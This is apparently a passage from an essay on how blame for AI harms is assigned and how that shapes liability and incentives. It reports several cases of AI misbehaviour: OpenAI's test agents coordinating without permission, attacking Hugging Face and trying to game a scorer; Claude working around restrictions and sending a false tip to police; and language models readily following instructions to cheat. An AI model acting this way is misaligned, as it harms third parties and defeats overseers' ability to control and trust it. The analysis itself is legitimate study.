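Officials may also expect an algorithm to shield them from blame when it doesn't. In Kentucky, judges were about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline bail cases when the software recommended leniency. The researcher who found this suggests that judges expected to receive less of the blame if the defendant reoffended, because they had followed a recommendation. They could equally have found the advice persuasive, and the bail records can't show which explanation is right.

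### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Three prominent disputes over AI show how companies, victims and officials argue about blame outside experiments, but not how common their tactics are.

In 2023, families of deceased patients brought a class action against the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. The patients had been in Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of the public health insurance for older Americans. According to Killoran and Park, the families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied patients care that they needed after leaving hospital and that their doctors had approved. The families also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time but kept using it because the company expected fewer than 1% of patients to appeal.

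UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says that nH Predict was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still under way when Killoran and Park wrote about it in April 2026.

The families derive the 90% from denials that were reversed on appeal. If 100 of 10,000 patients who are denied care appeal and 90 of them win, that is alarming, but we still don't know how many of the other 9,900 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but very sick people may not appeal however strong their case is.

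UnitedHealth's defence relies on the human reviewers rather than on blaming the algorithm. It could be formally true even if the reviewers rarely departed from the algorithm's prediction. Testing it would require evidence of how often they departed from the prediction and what happened to them when they did. The families can produce denial letters and doctors' recommendations, but records of how the reviewers worked would be inside the company.

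### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. Cyber Daily quotes the company as saying that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been predicting.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an internal alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were the attackers. It said so publicly the next day, more than a week after the attack had peaked.

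In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving a cybersecurity test. DW reported that the models "went rogue". Both descriptions focus on the models, though OpenAI also disclosed that it had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test.

OpenAI went further in August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" about agents that can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI also admitted that it had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests and that one of its teams had noticed warning signs in late May. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and wrote that the incident should never have occurred.

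In its August account, OpenAI presented the agents' independence as the main lesson, but it also accepted a good deal of responsibility by making admissions that bear on whether it should and could have prevented the attack. The lack of human direction is relevant to whether OpenAI intended the attack, which nobody seriously suggests.

OpenAI had also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

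The investigators made no finding about whether OpenAI was at fault. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and of the company's own inquiry. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work. It acknowledged that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stood by its conclusions. Readers therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about the managers who ran the test, and an inquiry with those limits tends to keep attention on the agents even if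 every finding is correct.

State officials focused on OpenAI. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general ordered the company in early August to keep all its records of the intrusion. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, blames inadequate safeguards and oversight. It also says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, although OpenAI had said it was an internal prototype it never meant to release.

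California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

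Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, about two-thirds of the known incidents came out only because a state investigated.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI may have a fair complaint if the state ignores similar conduct elsewhere. But the argument partly weakens its defence against blame, because a company that knows of an industry-wide problem has more reason to expect it in its own tests. The argument also doesn't address the allegation about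 undisclosed incidents. The court has not yet decided any of these questions.

### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

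In one of the incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case. The tip was marked as spam, which supports Anthropic's view that it did little damage. The police, however, called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic could measure the impact of a false tip by what happened to that tip, while the police also had to consider the tips that their staff might have believed. People and procedures at Anthropic caused the entire delay, so describing what Claude did could not excuse it.

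### How disclosure moved the blame

| | nH Predict | Hugging Face | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party publicly named | UnitedHealth, by the families | An unidentified AI agent, by Hugging Face | Anthropic and its model, by Anthropic |
| Who held the main evidence | UnitedHealth | OpenAI, with some at Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| What the company emphasised | Human reviewers made the decisions | No human directed the agents | The impact was minimal |
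| Effect of later disclosure | No clear shift by April 2026 | Blame moved to OpenAI, then to its safeguards and candour | Criticism centred on the delay |

The Hugging Face case is the clearest example of blame shifting, with each disclosure bringing it closer to decisions that people at OpenAI had made. Hugging Face could tell from its own systems that an AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI had the records that identified the operator. Once OpenAI came forward, officials could ask about its monitoring, and after they investigated, California could accuse the company of withholding other incidents.

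In Philadelphia, the public had nobody to blame until Anthropic published its report, which exposed the company to criticism. The nH Predict dispute had no comparable disclosure, and UnitedHealth and the families still disagreed about who, or what, had made the decisions.

UnitedHealth stressed human control, because an insurer has to show that people exercised judgement over a patient's care. OpenAI, whose agents had attacked another company, stressed the lack of human direction, because it would have looked far worse if a person had ordered the attack. In both cases outsiders needed the company's internal records to check the claim. If OpenAI had missed the alert on 19 July, Hugging Face might still not know who had attacked it.

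## How juries turn blame into shares of liability

Companies make most of their arguments about blame in press statements. If a victim sues, a jury may have to weigh those arguments and assign each party a percentage of fault. State law uses those percentages to determine how much money the victim can collect. In some American states, a difference of one percentage point can determine whether the victim collects nearly all of the damages or none.

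### Four rules and one loss

Suppose the accounting client sues the firm and the developer for negligence over records worth $100,000. The jury puts 98% of the fault on the firm, 1% on the developer and 1% on the client, who never kept copies.

States differ on how the client's own 1% share of the fault affects his claim. Under comparative negligence, the court subtracts his share from the $100,000 in damages, so he can recover $99,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

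States also differ on how much each defendant owes. Under proportionate liability, each pays only for its own share, so the developer owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect everything he is owed from either defendant, and a defendant that pays more than its share can usually try to recover the excess from the other. The developer's 1% then matters little if the firm can pay, but if the firm is bankrupt, the developer can be left paying the full amount, as the table shows.

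| Rule on the client's own fault | Client recovers under proportionate liability | Client recovers under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | $1,000 | $99,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

Most states have chosen a compromise. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, lists only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia under contributory negligence. Most other states reduce a victim's compensation for his share of the fault and deny it entirely once that share reaches 50% or, more often, 51%. The firm's companion chart, *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), lists seven states with full joint and several liability and 14 with proportionate liability. In the other 29, a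 defendant generally owes the full amount only if its share of the fault is large enough.

In *Coleman v. Soccer Association of Columbia* (2013), a 20-year-old volunteer coach had grabbed the crossbar of an unanchored soccer goal, which fell on his face. Surgeons put in three titanium plates. The jury found that the association's negligence had caused his injuries and that his own had contributed, so he recovered nothing. The verdict form had no question about how much he had contributed. The Court of Appeals of Maryland kept the rule that a plaintiff whose own negligence contributed to the injury recovers nothing, and left any change to the legislature.

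*Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987), a Florida Supreme Court case, involved a woman whose fiancé had rammed her car on a Disney World ride. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, and set her damages at $75,000. Disney's share was $750, but under joint and several liability it owed $64,500, which included the fiancé's share.

The court upheld that judgment after reviewing arguments from other states. Kansas's supreme court had seen nothing fair in making a defendant with 10% of the fault pay for the whole loss. The Illinois court had replied that a careless defendant may have been a cause of the entire injury, whatever percentage a jury gives it, and that without joint liability, an innocent victim would bear the loss if one defendant couldn't pay. Florida later sided with Kansas when a 2006 amendment completely abolished joint and several liability there, according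 to RumbergerKirk's *Potential Exposure Under Florida’s Evolving Joint and Several Liability Landscape*. As a result, Tesla owed compensation in the Benavides case only for its own 33% of the fault.

### An experiment with 199 mock jurors

A jury can't assign a share of the fault to an AI system, because the system isn't a legal person and can't be a defendant. Real verdicts therefore can't show whether jurors blamed the AI or what they did with that blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 199 Americans to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI.

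In one of the accidents, which resembles the bookkeeping case, the owner of an online shop shares a web server with his neighbour, who runs a restaurant. The shop owner manages the server but ignores two emails recommending free backups. The neighbour gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the shop's data. The AI finds the server full and deletes old order records without asking. Most of them belong to the shop, which loses $100,000.

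In the other stories, a scammer fakes a kidnapping with a cloned voice, a man damages his kidneys by adding fasting to an AI's diet plan, and a chatbot reproduces parts of an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded.

Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault. A party was at fault only if it had been careless, the harm would probably not have happened without that carelessness, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that had developed and deployed it. Next, the researchers told them that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how the law would convert their percentages into money and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

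At the start, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one story. They did so in 40% of responses about the novel and 37% of those about the server, but in only 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet. The researchers wrote those last two stories so that the company's product did not clearly contribute to the harm. People who credited AI systems with more self-control or feeling were hardly more likely to blame one.

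Some participants treated the AI almost as a separate culprit. One gave it 65% of the fault for the deleted orders and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but wrote that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed deletion.

### Where the AI's share goes

Once jurors can no longer blame the AI, they have to assign its share of the blame to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues call the part that goes to the user or the victim, rather than the deployer, "blame leakage." They measure it against two benchmarks.

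The first benchmark assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee. Any net increase for the victim and the user is then leakage:

absolute leakage = change in victim's share + change in user's share

Because the shares always add up to 100, this equals the AI's original share minus whatever the deployer gained.

The second benchmark removes the AI and scales up everyone else's share in proportion. If the AI's original share was *a*, each party's benchmark is

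proportional benchmark = 100 × original share / (100 − *a*)

and leakage is whatever the victim and user receive above it:

proportional leakage = (victim's new share − victim's benchmark) + (user's new share − user's benchmark)

Three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked novel identically at first, giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Redistributing the AI's share proportionally gives benchmarks of about 11.8% for the victim, 47.1% for the deployer and 41.2% for the user. When the AI was no longer an option, the three gave different answers.

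| What the juror did | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −8 |
| Scaled everyone up | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| Shifted blame to the victim and user | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17 |

The last juror added 15 points to the victim's share and 10 to the user's. Those 25 points are more than the AI ever had because the juror also took 10 points off the deployer. If the loss was $100,000 and the state used comparative negligence, the victim could have recovered $90,000 under the first juror's verdict but $75,000 under the last one's. In a contributory negligence state, he would have recovered nothing in any of these cases because even 10% fault bars recovery, so leakage reduces a victim's recovery there only if he starts with no fault.

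### Why the answer is 73% or 27%

Participants gave the AI some fault in 97 responses. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them, or 73%. It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 responses, or 27%. (The other two had put all the fault on the AI, which left nothing to scale up.)

The gap comes mostly from jurors like the one who answered 12, 47 and 41. That juror kept the three parties' relative shares the same, but the user and victim together still received 8 more points. The absolute measure counts that increase as leakage, while the proportional measure doesn't.

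If the deployer should answer for everything its AI does, the 73% is the right figure, because in all those cases someone else took on part of the AI's share. The 27% is better evidence that jurors actively favoured the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues chose proportional scaling partly because American courts commonly divide a bankrupt defendant's share that way. In one California case, a court raised the solvent defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

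Even the lower figure can include jurors with no wish to protect the company. Suppose a fourth juror had split the AI's 15 points equally, giving 15, 45 and 40. The victim would be about 3 points above his benchmark, which the researchers would count as leakage. The sample is also small. If the 95 responses are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 37%.

Some of the shift in blame may also have come from participants reconsidering the case. Every participant lost the option of blaming the AI, so no comparison group reconsidered the case with that option still available. Blaming the victim more isn't always a mistake. The shop owner had ignored two warnings about backups, and the researchers had written the story so that he deserved about half the fault.

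The participants were paid online volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree who had passed a reading test on legal fault. Each read a paragraph and decided alone. Real jurors deliberate, and they hear lawyers, who would argue over the same points that influenced these participants. A victim's lawyer could argue, as one participant did unprompted, that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". A deployer's lawyer would bring up the missing backups. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy wouldn't prevent this argument, because the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows a defendant to present evidence of anyone else's comparative fault, including the user's or the victim's.

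### Telling jurors what their percentages will cost

A juror who knows that a victim found 50% at fault will receive nothing might assign the victim 49%. Nguyen and colleagues expected some adjustment of this kind when they explained the rules to participants. They taught some participants only comparative negligence and proportionate liability, under which a small change in fault changes the payment only slightly. The others learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as contributory negligence or a bar at 50%.

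None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together, they raised the chance that a participant's final answer favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. Participants who had learned about a threshold crossed it in only 10 of 258 responses, compared with 3 of 131 among those who hadn't.

A few of those changes look strategic. One participant lowered the shop owner's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to recover something, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, the point at which it could owe the full amount, and justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the novel safe, though there was no such promise in the story. None of the participants who explained crossing a threshold mentioned the money.

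This is reassuring about jurors' honesty, but the test was weak in places. Only 23% of the responses used to test contributory negligence initially put the victim's fault between 1% and 20%, the range where the researchers thought a sympathetic juror would be most tempted to reduce it to zero. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2012 comparison of real verdicts by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim in states with a 51% bar than in states with no bar. The states may differ in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if some jurors adjust their findings to get victims paid.

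### Making careless deployers and users jointly liable

Nguyen and colleagues propose that two or more parties who unintentionally cause a single harm by carelessly deploying or using generative AI should be jointly and severally liable, even in states that normally use proportionate liability. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

The exception would help most when the user can't pay. The table takes the three jurors' answers, a $100,000 loss and comparative negligence.

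| Shares for victim, deployer and user | Victim recovers if both can pay | If the user can't pay, proportionate liability | If the user can't pay, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 55, 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12, 47, 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25, 30, 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Under the last juror's verdict, the exception would be worth $45,000 to the victim. It would not undo the 15 points of blame that had shifted to him, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't help when blame shifts only to the victim. It also requires jurors to find the deployer at least slightly careless, so a deployer with no fault would still owe nothing.

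Disney objected that under joint and several liability, a company with 1% of the fault could pay for nearly all of the harm, and a jury that feels sorry for the victim needs to find only that 1%. Nguyen and colleagues reply that their participants seldom invented fault to get a victim paid. In two of the 68 responses under this rule, the deployer went from no fault to some. But the confidence interval for the rule's estimated effect extends to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to dismiss the objection.

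The exception would also apply to users. If the deployer in the first row went bankrupt, a user with 35% of the fault could owe $90,000. Nguyen and colleagues recognise that small developers and deployers could also face heavier liability, but think the benefits justify this.

Under a Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027, courts will divide fault for discrimination by automated decision systems between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*). The law adds no new joint and several liability, and a developer is liable only if the customer used the system as the developer intended.

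Colorado's law also deals with the division between the company that builds an AI and the company that deploys it. The experiment left this out, since one company had done both in all four stories. Nguyen and colleagues argue that separate companies can settle their shares of liability by contract. This works for the companies but not necessarily for the victim. If the accounting firm is bankrupt and the state uses proportionate liability, the client's compensation depends on how much fault jurors assign to the developer. Nobody has tested whether jurors who can't blame an AI would pass its share to the company that built it or the one that chose to use it.

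Shifting liability to the user would matter less in the bookkeeping case than in the server story, because the bookkeeping user is the firm's employee, and employers generally have to pay for harm that employees carelessly cause at work. The restaurant owner had no employer to pay for him.

### Whether jurors are harder on companies

Jurors may expect more of a company than of an individual, which could shift blame back towards the deployer. In *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing*, Hans and Ermann (1989) had 201 American students read about five workers who suffered lung damage while clearing toxic debris from a vacant lot. Four had complained of dizziness, but their employer had told them to carry on. The students all read the same story, except that the employer was "Mr. Jones" for half of them and the "Jones Corporation" for the other half.

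Students awarded the workers an average of $151,584 against Mr. Jones and $247,610 against the corporation, about 63% more. They judged the corporation more reckless for doing the same thing. Judgments of recklessness predicted the awards much better than beliefs about the corporation's finances did, so its ability to pay doesn't appear to explain the difference.

*Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* reports a stricter test in which people on jury duty read about a defendant who was a poor individual, a wealthy individual or a corporation with the same assets as the wealthy individual. They found the corporation liable more often than the wealthy individual and awarded more against it, but treated the two individuals alike. In a second experiment, participants also awarded more against wealthy individuals who had caused harm in business rather than in private life. Perhaps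 people expect greater care from anyone acting commercially.

This higher standard probably raises a deployer's share of the fault, but it doesn't seem to prevent leakage. In Nguyen and colleagues' stories, the deployer was a corporation and the users were individuals, so the jurors' answers should already have reflected any extra strictness towards companies, yet blame still leaked. Jurors might have been even more lenient towards a lone programmer, but the experiment didn't vary the type of deployer.

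Higher awards against a company also don't necessarily mean that jurors assign it a larger percentage of the fault. The students in Hans and Ermann's study ranked the parties' responsibility in much the same order whether the employer was a man or a corporation. Nguyen and colleagues note that in Hans's later research, jurors were more suspicious of the injured people who sued, which could increase the victims' share of the fault.

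In the bookkeeping case, the firm and the developer are both companies, so jurors could hold both to the higher standard. That might reduce the client's share, but it would do little to help jurors divide the rest between the firm and the developer.

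## How misplaced blame changes incentives to prevent harm

When companies decide how much to spend on preventing accidents, they try to predict how a jury would divide the blame. If a developer expects someone else to take most of the blame, it may skip a precaution that would have saved more than it cost.

### A $30 precaution that nobody takes

Suppose a developer runs its own agent and sells the service directly to a self-employed bookkeeper, the user. On each large job, the agent has a 10% chance of destroying records worth $1,000 to a client, so the expected harm is $100. For $30, the developer could make the agent keep copies of what it deletes, which would cut the chance of a loss to 5%. The user could spend $20 worth of her time checking the agent's plan, but the plan is hard to read, so this would only cut the chance to 9%.

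The developer's precaution prevents $50 of expected harm for $30, so it is worth taking. The user's prevents $10 for $20, so it isn't. But a party that looks only at its own costs will take a precaution if

share of the loss × reduction in expected harm > cost of the precaution.

The developer therefore keeps copies only if it expects to bear more than 60% of the loss (30 / 50). The user won't check the plan even if she bears the whole loss.

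If they expect a 55/45 split, keeping copies would save the developer $27.50 but cost it $30. Neither party acts, so the expected harm stays at $100. If the developer had kept copies, the harm and the precaution together would have cost $80.

In this example, cutting the developer's share from 90% to 65% changes who pays but not the chance of an accident, while cutting it further to 55% doubles that chance. Shifting blame from the AI to users and victims, as mock jurors did, could therefore make accidents much more likely or have no effect, depending on where the developer's share started. Real precautions usually come in degrees, so care would probably decline more gradually.

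The developer also has to consider whether anyone will trace the loss to it. If there is a 70% chance of that and the developer would then get 80% of the blame, its expected share is only 56%, so it won't keep copies.

### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

According to *Guido Calabresi on Torts* (2008), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that courts stop looking for fault and put liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. In the example, that party is the developer, who would spend 60 cents for each dollar of harm prevented. The user's precaution has a lower price, but she would spend $2 for each dollar of harm it prevented. Someone who blames the user because checking would have been so easy is considering only the price of the check, and not how little harm it prevents.

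A court may not know the costs of an accident or of avoiding it. In their 1972 article on strict liability, Calabresi and Hirschoff asked instead which party was better placed to weigh those costs against each other. For an AI agent, that will often be the developer or the deployer, because they see many jobs and the user sees only her own.

The parties also need to predict what the court will decide. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) studied accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone. If neither knows what care would cost the other, neither can tell whom a court will hold liable. Each also benefits when the other takes care, because neither bears a loss if the accident is prevented. As a result, both spend too little on care, which Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call the tragedy of common safety. A developer and an accounting firm could easily be in this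 position, each assuming that the other has arranged the backups.

In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) find that sharing a loss between the parties can be better than charging it all to one of them, for instance when they are similarly good at avoiding the risk.

### Shared results and hidden effort

Economists know the 55/45 problem from the study of teams. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that when members share what they produce and can't observe one another's effort, no way of dividing the whole output will make them all work as hard as would be best for the group. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains that this is because a member who slacks off keeps the full benefit of working less but shares the loss of output with everyone else.

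Holmstrom's solution was to let an outsider absorb the difference, so that the members' shares don't have to add up to the whole. Suppose the developer and the user each had to pay the full $1,000 after an accident. The developer would then keep copies, and the user would still be right to skip her check. Together they would pay $2,000 for a $1,000 loss. The extra $1,000 should go to someone other than the client, who would otherwise profit from losing his records. Reputations already work a little like this, because customers can blame two companies fully for the same accident.

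Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, applied similar reasoning to voters, who see results but not what politicians did to produce them. In his model, the result is the politician's effort multiplied by luck, and voters re-elect him if it clears a bar they set. He learns how lucky he is before deciding how hard to work, then does just enough to clear the bar, or nothing if that would take more effort than the office is worth to him. Raising the bar makes him work harder, until it is so high that he gives up. In the simplest version, voters do best with a bar that he tries to clear only half the time.

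Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, corrected part of Ferejohn's solution. They showed that voters get more effort from incumbents by starting with a high standard and lowering it over time.

Ferejohn also found that voters lose control of a politician if each voter judges him only by what that voter personally received. The politician needs only a majority, so he can play voters off against each other until he no longer has to offer them anything. Voters regain control by agreeing to judge him on the overall result. Customers of AI developers might have the same problem. If every customer stops complaining once he gets his own refund, the developer may find it cheaper to pay the loudest customers than to fix the agent.

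### Whether a negligence standard keeps everyone careful

So far the developer has had to pay its share of the loss even if it was careful. Most accident law works differently, which is a serious objection to the 60% figure. Under the usual negligence rule, an injurer pays for the harm only if it failed to take due care (Shavell, 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). By spending $30 on the precaution, the developer would avoid its share of the whole $100 of expected harm, not just of the $50 that the precaution prevents.

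| Developer's share of the loss | Saved by taking care if it pays regardless of fault | Saved by taking care if it pays only when careless |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 | $100 |
| 65% | $32.50 | $65 |
| 55% | $27.50 | $55 |
| 25% | $12.50 | $25 |

Under negligence, the developer keeps copies whenever doing so saves it more than $30, so expecting 30% of the blame is enough to motivate it. Jurors could therefore wrongly assign 45% to the user without making anyone less safe. Shavell shows that if courts set the right standard, injurers and victims take the right amount of care, even under comparative negligence. The client also has a reason to keep his own copies, because he bears the loss if nobody was careless.

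This result depends partly on how courts treat accidents that would have happened anyway. In the example, keeping copies prevents only half of the losses. If courts could identify the other half and didn't make the developer pay for them, the developer's saving from keeping copies, at a 55% share, would fall back to $27.50. Shavell notes that courts often lack the information to do this.

Unclear standards can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If the developer expects courts to accept a $2 warning label as due care, it will add the label and skip the copies. But uncertainty can also have the opposite effect, because a company that fears a court's mistakes may take more care than necessary. There is little settled practice for AI agents, so it is hard to say which effect will be larger.

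Conduct that courts can't easily observe is a bigger problem. If a court would discover the skipped precaution only half the time, then at a 55% share the developer's expected cost of being careless drops from $55 to $27.50, and the developer stops keeping copies. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For a developer, it might be how seriously staff took a worrying test result.

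Courts applying a negligence standard also tend to look at how carefully a company acted, not how much of the activity it carried out. A developer that keeps copies pays nothing for the $50 of expected harm remaining on each job, so it has a reason to sell the agent even for jobs worth less than that harm.

Finally, negligence liability doesn't deter a company that can't pay damages. If the developer has only $250 to lose, a 10% chance of an accident costs it at most $25 on average, so it won't spend $30 on prevention, no matter how much of the blame a jury would give it.

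### Evidence that unclear responsibility changes conduct

If unclear responsibility weakens incentives, governments should behave worse where voters can't tell who is in charge. In *Clarity of responsibility and corruption* (2007), Margit Tavits found that countries whose institutions make responsibility clearer have less corruption. A later book, *Clarity of Responsibility, Accountability, and Corruption*, reports the same pattern for perceived corruption in data tracking countries over time.

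The evidence on economic policy is weaker. Kiewiet (2000), in *Economic Retrospective Voting and Incentives for Policymaking*, expected governments to do more favours for special interests when responsibility was unclear. Such governments did seem more inclined to over-regulate and spent more on transfers and subsidies, but he found no discernible difference on several other policies. Countries with clear responsibility differ from others in many ways, so neither comparison shows that clarity caused the better conduct.

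Experiments with AI provide better evidence of cause and effect, though on a slightly different question. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls that only they could see, and paid them 1 to 6 cents per roll depending on the number they reported. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Among those who had to let a machine report for them, about 75% were honest when they wrote a rule stating what to report for each roll, about half when they trained the machine by choosing example data, and about 15% when they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results.

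People who used the dial never had to tell the machine to lie, which may have made it easier for them to see themselves as honest. Nobody faced punishment in any version, so the experiment doesn't show how people act when they expect others to be held liable. It does suggest that vague instructions make misconduct easier, and users often give AI agents a goal and leave the method to them.

Köbis and colleagues also compared how human and AI agents responded to written instructions. In the die-roll task, people didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. But when told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while language models complied roughly 60% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current models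 may refuse more often. Explicitly forbidding the particular form of cheating reduced it the most. An employee who refuses a bad order can prevent harm even if nobody would assign blame correctly, and a firm may lose that safeguard when it replaces her with an AI agent.

### When heavy blame backfires

Rasmusen begins his paper with Mark Twain's joke that France has few railway accidents because somebody has to hang for each one. Hospitals and airlines have learned that harsh punishment can also lead people to report fewer accidents without making anyone safer.

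In a 1996 study of hospital nursing units, Amy Edmondson expected the better-led teams to have fewer recorded drug errors, but they had more. An observer who didn't know the error rates found that nurses in some units discussed mistakes openly, while those in others feared punishment and kept quiet. The study covered only eight units, but it shows how a low error count can mean that staff are afraid to report mistakes.

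In 2001, Denmark passed a law protecting air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Reports at Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, rose from about 15 in the year before the law to more than 900 in the year after. The increase came from controllers reporting problems that managers had never heard about and so couldn't have fixed, not from flying becoming more dangerous.

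American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. An AI company could similarly protect an engineer who reports that an agent has escaped its restrictions, and the company could still pay for the damage. But if the company expects heavy blame for every incident it discloses, its managers have a reason to discourage reports. Anthropic drew criticism over the false tip to the Philadelphia police after disclosing it, and other developers who saw this might decide to disclose less.

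Blaming a company for harm it didn't cause can also drive useful services off the market. Suppose the developer in the example earns $90 per job before paying for precautions and accidents. If it keeps copies and pays for all the remaining harm, it spends $80 and makes $10. If courts also charge it an average of $15 per job for records that faulty disks destroyed, it loses $5 per job and withdraws the agent, even though the agent was worth more than the precautions and harm it was responsible for. Something similar happened with the whooping cough vaccine in the United States. Several manufacturers stopped making it in the 1980s after parents sued over brain damage, which later research did not link to the vaccine. In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund to keep vaccines available.

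An employee who expects to be blamed for every deletion she approves may refuse the job of approving them. If she can't refuse, she can protect herself by rejecting almost everything the agent proposes. That makes the agent useless, and the firm may then remove the approval step.

### Punishing people who had no part in the harm

When people blame an uninvolved group, the responsible party gains no extra incentive to prevent harm. Suppose that after each accident politicians cancel foreign programmers' visas, which costs the programmers $600, while the developer pays only 20% of the client's loss. Keeping copies would cost the developer $30 and save it only $10, so it doesn't keep them. The chance of an accident stays at 10%, and the total expected cost rises from $100 to $160. If the public had held the developer responsible, it would have kept copies and the total would have been $80.

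The programmers can't reduce the risk either, because they have no control over the agent. A payment from the developer would at least compensate the client, but a cancelled visa gives him nothing.

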